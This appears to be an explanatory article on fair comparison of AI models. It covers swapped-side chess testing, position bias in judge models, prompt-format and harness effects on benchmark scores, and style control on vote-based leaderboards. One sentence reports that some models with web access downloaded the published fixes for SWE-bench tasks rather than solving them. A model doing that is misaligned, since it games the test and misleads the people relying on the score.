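An evaluator can assign sides at random without knowing how large the advantage is. RewardBench, a test of judge models, lists the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shuffled the answers in each RewardBench pair before using them. Randomising favours neither model in the long run, but in any one test a model may get the better side more often by chance, so the setup advantage becomes a matter of luck.

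Another remedy is to estimate the advantage by fitting h. With only two models, this requires games in both orders. With three, it can work even if each pair has met in only one order, and *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for when it does. Suppose A always goes first against B and C, and B always goes first against C. The log-odds for A against B and for B against C add up to s_A − s_C + 2h. Subtracting the log-odds for A against C, which are s_A − s_C + h, leaves h. This result depends on the assumption that h is the same in all three pairings.

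The strongest remedy is to play each position twice, with the sides swapped. Consider two equally strong chess engines and an opening from which White wins 90% of games and Black wins the rest. Engine A's expected score is 0.9 with White and 0.1 with Black. The variance of its score in each game is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, so the variance of its total over the pair is 0.18. An analyst who knew only that A wins half its games overall, and treated each game as an independent even chance, would calculate a variance of 0.25 per game and 0.50 for the pair.

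| A's result over two games | Same opening, sides swapped | Two independent even chances |
|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 9% | 25% |
| One win and one loss | 82% | 50% |
| Two losses | 9% | 25% |
| Variance of the total | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The right-hand column would be correct if the evaluator tossed a coin for sides before each game. Over 200 games, the standard error of A's score would then be 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for swapped pairs. With random sides, the evaluator would need almost three times as many games for the same precision. An evaluator who swaps sides but still calculates with 0.50 gets error margins that are much too wide.

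Estimating one average advantage for White would work less well than playing each opening twice with sides swapped, because some openings favour White more than others. Michel (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, a thread on a chess programming forum, discussed a collection of 40,456 short openings used to test engines. Another contributor, Kai Laskos, picked 100 of them at random and had the engine Stockfish play itself 100 times from each. White's average advantage was 16 Elo points, but the standard deviation between openings was 77, or about 70 after subtracting the variance due to luck in 100 games. Other rough estimates of this standard deviation in the thread ranged from 53 to 81. A single term for White would correct only for the 16-point average, whereas a swapped pair cancels the advantage of the particular opening played.

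### The five-outcome model

Stockfish's developers test changes to the engine by having the new version play the old one on a network of computers called Fishtest. Strong engines often draw, so the new version can score 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 points from a swapped pair. The pentanomial model, named after these five outcomes, treats the pair as the unit of analysis. Here is an invented test of 100 pairs:

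| Result of the pair | Points | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two losses | 0 | 3 |
| A loss and a draw | 0.5 | 20 |
| Two draws, or a win and a loss | 1 | 50 |
| A win and a draw | 1.5 | 22 |
| Two wins | 2 | 5 |

The average score per pair is 1.03 points, with a variance of 0.184. The older trinomial model treats all 200 games as independent and counts wins, draws and losses. If 14 of the 50 level pairs were a win and a loss, the new version has 46 wins, 114 draws and 40 losses, which gives a variance of 0.215 for two games. The pentanomial variance is 14% lower because an opening that favours White helps the new version in one game of the pair and hurts it in the other. The analyst doesn't need to know which openings were unbalanced, since the pair counts already include their effect.

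In real tests, Michel measured a variance reduction of about 15%, and Laskos measured 9% to 17%. These are far below the 64% reduction in the 90% example because most openings in the collection were much closer to balanced. A 15% reduction means the same precision takes 15% fewer games, and Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes the saving as substantial. Stockfish's developers also use the difference between the two models' results to estimate how unbalanced their openings typically are.

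The distinction matters for Fishtest's sequential tests, which stop once the evidence is strong enough and assume that results are independent. When a forum member objected that games with reversed colours are not independent, the engine tester Andrew Grant (2024) replied in *Self testing vs Gauntlets* that Fishtest and a similar system, OpenBench, avoid the problem by using pentanomial results.

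### Position bias in judge models

Position bias is a judge's lasting tendency to favour the answer in a particular position. Among human voters, Arena found a preference for the left-hand answer in one source of votes, while votes on Compar:IA, a French comparison site, show no position bias. For judge models, evaluators can measure it by presenting the same two answers in both orders. If the judge chooses the first answer both times, it has picked a different model each time. Let F be the share of pairs in which this happens, and S the share in which the judge chooses the second answer both times. Without ties:

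flip rate = F + S

share of verdicts for the first answer = 0.5 + (F − S)/2

A judge can have a high flip rate but almost no overall bias if it favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that GPT-4, the leading judge at the time, was consistent in only 65.0% of pairs on this test. Adding three sample judgements to its instructions raised this to 77.5%, but the paper cautions that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate.

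Current judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them on MT-Bench in March and April 2026 and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen's verdicts were almost identical from one run to the next, so an evaluator who checked only repeatability would have thought it an excellent judge. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and the results might differ with it on.

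Some verdicts flip after a swap by luck, because a judge may give a different verdict on the same input. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, separated luck from position bias by asking judges to compare edited images, then repeating the question with the images in the same order and in swapped order. Qwen3.5 reversed 10.5% of its verdicts on an identical repeat and 60.9% after a swap, so most of its flips after a swap came from position bias.

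Flips also tend to be more common when the questions are harder. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench. Weak judges can be very inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that, in a sample of 1,120 answer pairs, Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%.

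Among newer judges compared in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict least often when the order of the two answers was reversed. JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities instead of text, changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs (5%). On JudgeBench, JEV was more accurate when the better answer came second, but on another benchmark, RM-Bench, it was more accurate when the better answer came first.

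A single bias figure for each judge is therefore not enough. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) identified 908 comparisons of summaries in which the same model's verdict depended on the order. The model chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them, and the summary shown first both times in only one.

The layout of the prompt can reverse the bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. Each judge had to choose a winner in 1,200 pairs, shown in both orders, with the article placed either before or after the summaries.

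| Judge | Place of the article | First summary chosen both times | Second summary chosen both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19.3% | 5.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% |
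| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. The evidence for this is indirect. The pairs whose verdicts flipped were barely more alike than the others, but nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases, so similarity varied little between pairs.

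### When a judge reverses its verdict

Under MT-Bench's rule, a model wins a pair only if the judge chooses its answer in both orders, and every other pair is a tie. This prevents position from deciding those pairs, but it can produce many ties even when one model is stronger. Suppose A leads B by 0.5 in log-odds, or 87 Elo points, and the judge's bias adds 1.0 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. A then wins 82% of the time when first and 38% when second. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge picks A twice in 31% of pairs and B twice in 11%, and the remaining 58% are ties.

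Counting each reversal as half a win for each model gives A a score of 60%, which corresponds to a lead of 69 points instead of the true 87. If the reversals are dropped, A wins 73% of the remaining pairs, which corresponds to a lead of 174 points, exactly double the true one. Halving that figure gives the correct lead but uses only 42% of the pairs.

Counting a tie as half a win gives the same score as averaging the two orders. Cai and colleagues point out that a single set of Bradley-Terry strengths generally can't reproduce such averages, because the distortion depends on how far apart the models are in strength. They instead fitted a separate order term for each of 21 judges, using more than 410,000 judgements. When they swapped the order in only 5% of comparisons, a fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the fit with order terms remained stable.

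Recording a tie also discards how strongly the judge preferred each answer. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) uses verdicts on a five-step scale from −2 to 2 and averages them over both orders. If the judge rates A much better (+2) when A comes first and B slightly better (−1) after the swap, the average is +0.5 in A's favour, whereas the result under the strict rule would be a tie.

Letting the judge itself declare a tie does not reliably reduce the effect of order. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their basic prompt, the order of the summaries affected the verdict more often in six of eight settings, partly because judges chose a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. The option worked better when judges scored each criterion separately and first wrote an analysis of the summaries. Together, the analysis and the "Equal" option cut disagreement between orders by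 44% to 65%. But the judges then named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, compared with 37% to 73% with the analysis alone. Without human ratings, nobody can tell how many of the extra ties were between equally good summaries.

Another option is to send doubtful pairs to a better judge. Only 3 of JEV's 95 flips had a confidence of 90% or more, so low confidence was a useful warning. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's confident verdicts and passed the other 31% of pairs to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

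### Advantages that survive a swap

Swapping cancels an advantage only if it is worth the same to both competitors. Bolivia's national football team plays home games in La Paz, 3,600 metres above sea level, where it beat Argentina 6–1 in 2009. Visiting players are less used to the thin air, so home ground may be worth more to Bolivia than to most teams. If h_A and h_B are the two teams' own home advantages, the average log-odds over a home game and an away game are:

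s_A − s_B + (h_A − h_B)/2

If home ground were worth 200 Elo points to Bolivia and 100 to Argentina, playing once in each country would still overstate Bolivia's strength relative to Argentina's by an average of 50 points. Similarly, a model that puts its conclusion in the first sentence might gain more than its rival from being read first.

Other advantages don't depend on side or order. A chess opening may lead to positions that one engine plays well with either colour, and a judge may favour long answers in either position. When Zarei and colleagues compared summaries without controlling their length, the longer one won about 74% of decided pairs, even though every judge saw both orders. After they limited each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, this fell to 57%.

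## Advantages from prompt format and test configuration

Identical test conditions can still favour one model. Suppose an evaluator wants every reply to end with an answer in a set format, such as "Answer: (C)". If model A's developer trained it on tests that use this format and model B's developer did not, A has a setup advantage. Swapping the models can't remove this advantage, because both already take the test under the same conditions.

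An evaluator's choices include the wording and layout of the prompt, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), the rule for finding the answer in a reply, and the maximum length of a reply in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, it runs inside software called a harness. The harness supplies the tools, returns the results of each action to the model, shortens the history when it grows too long, and controls when the run ends.

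### Main effects and interactions

A format has a main effect if it raises or lowers scores across all models, and an interaction if it changes one model's score more than another's. Format 2 lowers scores by an average of 6 points in both halves of this invented table.

| | A, main effect only | B, main effect only | A, with interaction | B, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format 1 | 70 | 68 | 70 | 68 |
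| Format 2 | 64 | 62 | 60 | 66 |

On the left, both models lose 6 points and A stays 2 points ahead. On the right, A loses 10 and B loses 2, so B takes the lead. In general, the score of model m with format f is the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect a_m + format effect b_f + interaction g_mf

A's lead over B with that format is then:

lead = (a_A − a_B) + (g_Af − g_Bf)

The format effect b_f adds the same amount to both models' scores and cancels when they are compared, so only the interaction can reverse a ranking. The interaction for one cell of the table is the score minus the model's average and the format's average, plus the overall average. For A with Format 1 in the right-hand half, that is 70 − 65 − 69 + 66, or +2. A small interaction may leave the order unchanged. For example, if Format 2 lowered A's score by 7 points and B's by 6, A would still lead by 1.

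### Early evidence on formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested several models of the time on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They used ten prompt formats for each task, which differed only in punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. The median gap between a model's scores on its best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points for Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta.

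Some of these effects depended on the model, and how well a format suited one model was only weakly related to how well it suited another. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so an evaluator who used only one of the formats would have had good evidence for a conclusion that the other format contradicted.

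### Correct answers that the scorer misses

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by checking which permitted answer it gave the highest probability, rather than by reading a written reply. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that such rigid scoring had created much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. A model that could answer correctly might be marked wrong because its most likely reply began with words the scoring method did not allow for.

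In one study, seven models answered the same questions in 12 prompt templates, and a judge model compared their full replies with the correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, rigid scoring put the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The judge also raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. Strict scoring by a program can work as well if it recognises equivalent answers. On MATH, where the program could recognise equal formulas, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

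Some sensitivity remained even with better scoring. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for the judge on this test, but that figure includes three commercial models, and models far apart in ability keep their order more easily. When people marked Gemma 2's replies to 50 of these questions, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates on only 52% of the questions.

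Changing the prompt template can change many of a model's answers while its total score stays steady, because a template may help with one question and hurt with the next. In a long test, most of these changes cancel. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) estimates that, for this reason, comparing only the best and worst templates misses more than half of a model's sensitivity to the template.

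Replies that run out of tokens cause a similar scoring problem. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried five prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With four of them, average accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.3%. The fifth did not ask for a letter, and many replies broke off before reaching an answer. Without the fifth prompt, differences between prompts account for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. If it were included and its unfinished replies counted as wrong, the share would be 70%.

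### How much of the variance comes from prompts

The share of variation due to prompts depends heavily on the task. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They collected 100 replies from each model to each of ten prompts, which let them separate the effect of the prompt from luck in sampling.

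| Measure | Prompt | Model | Interaction of model and prompt | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of ideas | 36% | 41% | 12% | 11% |
| Number of ideas | 4% | 51% | 11% | 34% |

Some prompts were more demanding than others, for example instructing the model to act as a highly creative person, so a large main effect on originality is unsurprising. The 12% matters more for comparing models because the 36% applies equally to all of them.

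In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed prompts in ways that should not affect the correct answer, such as adding typos, extra spaces or stray quotation marks, or rephrasing the question. For each type of change, they averaged the largest drop in score over six multiple-choice tests. Typos and other changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Rephrasing lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7, so an evaluator's choice of wording could noticeably change the gap between them. Among six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

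These figures probably overstate the effect of prompts. The researchers ran each condition once, so some of the variation may be prediction noise, and they therefore describe their estimate of the prompts' share of variance as an upper bound. Taking the largest of several drops also tends to select an unlucky run.

On MMLU, Romanou and colleagues' estimate is more than half, compared with Messing's 2.7%. Theirs is a share of the variance in whether individual answers are right, while Messing's is a share of the variance in the average score, where changes to individual answers largely cancel out. Messing's four remaining prompts were also all clean and clear. On a safety test that used judge models, Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording on its own for less than 0.5%.

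### Reasoning effort, temperature and internet access

Evaluators may run the same benchmark with different settings. The research group Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 among four popular software libraries for running benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, one model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

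Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of their runs. Because effort can affect scores, leaderboards often list the setting beside the model's name. One of Arena's agent rankings gives Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort 1,243 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at high effort 1,241. The settings differ, so the ranking does not show which model would lead at equal effort.

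Internet access can change what a test measures. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested models on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the original project's published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked internet access.

### Agent harnesses

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses. It also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, the harnesses Anthropic and OpenAI made for their own models. These are the results for those two models on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

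| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |
| Maker's own | 49.2% | 55.6% | −6.3 |

Each score comes from one counted run per task, so luck could explain some of these gaps. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, or about 0.9 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. GPT's lead in PI is 19 tasks, or 3.6 standard errors. The 38-point swing between those two harnesses is about 3.1 standard errors, which is good evidence of an interaction between model and harness but doesn't establish that Claude is better in OpenHands.

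The run records suggest how such interactions arise. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can leave the model waiting until the task's time runs out. GPT set its own limits on most commands. This is a useful skill, but it gives a model less of an advantage in a harness that sets time limits automatically. OpenHands ends a run when a model repeats the same failing action several times. This rule stopped 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without its content.

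Liu and Han measured how much of the difference between harnesses would also appear when rerunning the same harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of easier tasks, eight of 12 pairwise comparisons between harnesses showed differences within 5 points at 90% confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1%, 93.4% and 93.1% in the three harnesses, though scores this high leave little room for a large difference.

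One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. Many of its replies reached the output limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue them. The other was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

Averages across models hide effects like these. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. But the calculation includes only main effects, so it can't show whether changing the harness would reverse the order of two models. In a test of compliance with banking rules, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports average rates between 87% and 92% for five harnesses. One Qwen model was the most compliant of four models in one harness, at 93.6%, and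 the least compliant in another, at 82.1%. This is suggestive evidence that the effect of a harness depends on the model, since luck alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 7% of the time.

### Four fairness rules

An evaluator who knows that configuration matters still has to choose one. The table shows four common rules for choosing, applied to the invented scores with an interaction.

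| Rule | Result in the example | What it measures | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for all | A by 2 with Format 1, B by 6 with Format 2 | Performance in one fixed setup | Models that happen to suit that setup |
| Each model's best prompt | A by 2 (70 to 68) | What a user can get after tuning | Sensitive models, and those that receive more tuning |
| Average over many prompts | B by 2 (67 to 65) | Typical performance across those prompts | Models that respond steadily |
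| Maker's recommended configuration | Depends on the recommendations | The product as its maker intends it to run | Companies with good advice and software |

Using the same prompt for all models takes little effort and is easy to check, and it suits a company that wants to put a new model into an existing product. But the prompt may favor one of the models if the evaluator wrote it while working with that model. Identical settings may not be equivalent either. Li and colleagues requested high reasoning effort in every harness but caution that this label may correspond to different amounts of thinking.

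Tuning a prompt for each model removes the penalty for an unfamiliar format. The evaluator has to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another, or the best result will partly reflect luck. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this with harnesses instead of prompts, comparing a separate choice for each of ten models with a single choice for all, from seven harnesses. On new tasks, the separate choices changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points, so the value of tuning depended on the measure of success.

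Averaging over prompts makes the result depend less on any one choice. Suppose interactions shift each model's score by an independent amount with standard deviation σ from one prompt to another. With V prompts, they add this much to the standard error of the gap between two models:

standard error from interactions = σ × √(2/V)

The formula does not include the number of questions, so asking more questions with the same prompt does not reduce this error. Messing applied the same reasoning to harnesses and estimated σ at 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A comparison in one harness would then have a standard error of 4.9 points from this source alone, and averaging over four harnesses would halve it to 2.5. On MMLU, an evaluator with a large budget could roughly halve the total error by spreading the work over several prompts. The average still depends on which prompts are in the collection,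 so if half of them are full of typos, it partly measures tolerance of typos.

The maker's configuration often helps a model. On SWE-bench Pro, another test of software work, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). But makers do not always know what suits their model best. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its highest score on two of three benchmarks, while on all three at least one other harness gave GPT-6 Astra a higher score than Codex did. Under the rule, the evaluator must also choose a configuration for any model whose maker recommends none.

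The right rule depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. A software team with a fixed harness needs the first rule, and a customer choosing between finished coding products needs the fourth. In either case, readers can interpret the result only if the evaluator publishes the configuration.

### Separate strengths for the parts of a system

If a leaderboard ranks whole systems, it can also try to work out how much each part contributes. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, set out Arena's method for this, the extended Bradley-Terry model. Each part has its own strength, and the strength of a system is the sum. For a system with a model m, a harness h and a set of tools t, the formula is:

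log-odds(A beats B) = (m_A + h_A + t_A) − (m_B + h_B + t_B)

If A's model is 60 Elo points stronger than B's, A's harness is 20 points weaker and the tools are the same, A leads by 40 points. Arena estimates all the strengths together by logistic regression, as it does for ordinary ratings. Yekollu, Bohra and colleagues used this approach in *A Platform for Evaluating and Comparing LLM Agents* for agents made up of a model, tools and a framework (software for building agents). The two sides can also have different kinds of parts. In RedTeam Arena, a human player competes against a model and a target phrase, so a player who wins with an easy phrase gets less credit.

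The data can separate the effects of two parts of a system, such as the model and its harness, only if those parts appear in different combinations. Suppose Claude always runs in Claude Code, GPT always runs in Codex, and the Claude system leads by 40 Elo points. Claude might be 40 points stronger than GPT and have an equally good harness, or it might be 60 points weaker and have a harness worth 100 points more. Both explanations predict the same results, however many battles there are.

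Testing a third system, GPT in Claude Code, separates the effect of the model from that of the harness. If Claude leads GPT by 10 points when both run in Claude Code, Claude is 10 points stronger than GPT. The other 30 points of the original lead must come from Claude Code's advantage over Codex.

To check whether the data can separate the effects of models and harnesses, the analyst draws a dot for every model and every harness, and a line between a model and a harness for each combination tested. If the lines connect all the dots, and battles link all the combinations directly or through others, the data determine every difference between models and every difference between harnesses. If the only combinations tested are Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, the drawing has two unconnected pieces, and the data can't separate the effects. If the two sides in each battle always used the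 same harness as each other, its strength would cancel, and the results could rank the models but not the harnesses.

Arena's formula can include a penalty on large strengths, which helps when there are few battles. A penalty can also make the software produce separate strengths for parts, such as a model and its harness, that the data can't tell apart. If the two always appear together and are jointly worth 100 points, one common penalty, based on the squares of the strengths, gives each of them 50, but that equal split comes from the penalty and is not evidence about either part. Another common penalty, based on absolute values, is the same size whether the split is 50 and 50 or 90 and 10.

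The extended model also assumes that model and harness strengths add up without interacting. It would therefore estimate the same gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in every harness, whereas the measured gap on Terminal-Bench 4 ranged from 8 points in Claude's favour to 30 in GPT's. The single fitted gap would be a compromise that depended on which harnesses appeared most often. An analyst can allow for interactions by giving each combination of model and harness its own strength. For five models and four harnesses, that raises the number of differences to estimate from 7 to 19, and each combination needs enough battles.

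## Answer style and length in human votes

If voters like long answers with headings, lists and bold text, a model that writes them gains rating points, and nobody can tell from the rating how many of those points came from presentation. Evaluators can adjust for this with style control, which adds terms for differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model and estimates the ratings as if the answers were equal in both.

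### The style-controlled equation

The equation has one extra term for each feature of style:

log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is a difference between the two answers in a battle, such as how much longer A's answer is. Each γ is how much one unit of that difference adds to A's log-odds of winning, and the fit estimates it along with the models' strengths. Arena says it uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because such terms are easy to add.

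Arena measures a difference in length relative to the total length of the two answers:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

On this measure, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart.

Suppose A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200, so z is 400/800, or 0.5. Suppose also that γ is 0.6 and A's strength is 0.2 below B's, which is 35 Elo points. A's log-odds of winning are −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.1, which gives A a 52.5% chance. With answers of equal length, the log-odds would be −0.2 and the chance 45%. If A wrote three times as much as B in every battle, A would be rated 17 points above B without the length term and 35 points below B with style control. Their relative length would never vary, so the estimate of γ would have to come from other models' battles, on the assumption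 that it applies to A and B too.

Researchers often report γ as a percentage change in the odds. If one unit of extra bold text raises the odds of winning by 19%, it multiplies them by 1.19, and the equivalent in Elo points is:

400 × log₁₀(1.19) = 30

When two models are equally strong, a 19% rise in one model's odds of winning, from 1 to 1.19, raises its chance of winning by only 4.3 percentage points, from 50% to 54.3%.

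### Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena's style control

Style control grew out of work on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model answers 805 fixed requests and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Judge models tend to favour long answers, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a developer could exploit this. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

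Their correction predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much longer the answer is than the baseline's, and how hard the request is for the baseline. The length term levels off, so a difference of three standard deviations counts only about 1.3 times as much as a difference of one. The researchers then set the length difference to zero and calculated the win rate the fitted model predicts. After this correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline scored 41.9% and 51.6%.

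The correction generally helped models that wrote briefly. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model from Snorkel AI, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places. Across 38 models, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). Arena's voters may themselves prefer longer answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that the corrected ranking is closer to capability.

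Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the idea to human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024). They added answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages as features. Length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place on hard prompts.

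Arena now applies style control to its text leaderboard by default and keeps the ranking without it on a separate page. For search, however, Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings the default in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat.

Leaderboards also choose which features to adjust for. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended Arena's method to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, another human-vote leaderboard, also adjusts for the time each answer takes to load (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). Its combined adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

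### The Compar:IA study

The most detailed study of style in human votes is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner, covering 116 models. The votes came from Compar:IA, which the French government has run since October 2024. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so the researchers reconstructed and measured only the text that each user could see when voting.

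They counted five kinds of formatting and the length of each answer, and added measures of readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. Their main measure of vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a 50-word window, averaged as the window moves through the answer. The simpler method, dividing the number of distinct words by the total, gives lower results for longer answers because common words recur.

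The table shows, for each feature, how much the odds of winning rise when an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation. Every fit also includes a strength term for each model.

| Feature | Fitted alone | Five formatting features together | With length and language added | Last column in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% | 18 |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 11 |
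| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 3 |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 6 |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4 |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% | 14 |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | 16.8% | 27 |

The full fit covers 127,092 votes, because some language measures were missing for the rest. The smaller sample doesn't explain the fall for bold text, because on those same votes the estimate fell from 20.4% with formatting alone to 11.0% with everything included.

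The estimates shrink because the features tend to occur together. Suppose one standard deviation more bold text and one standard deviation more length each add 0.10 to the log-odds, and the correlation between the two is 0.6. In a fit that includes only bold text, the estimate for bold text is its own effect plus 0.6 of the effect of length, or about 0.16, which is a 17% rise in the odds. A fit that includes both features gives 0.10, or 11%. Overlap also makes the separate estimates less certain. If the correlation were 0.9, each standard error would be about 2.3 times as large as for unrelated features.

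The 8.3% for length needs careful interpretation because the full fit also includes the simple measure of vocabulary that falls as answers get longer, so the two terms share much of the same information. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length to the formatting features alone, it had the largest coefficient, which shrank only after they added the language measures. The estimate for vocabulary variety is steadier because the moving window makes it almost unrelated to length. But a varied vocabulary may partly reflect specific or technical content, so the study does not establish that voters care about word choice itself.

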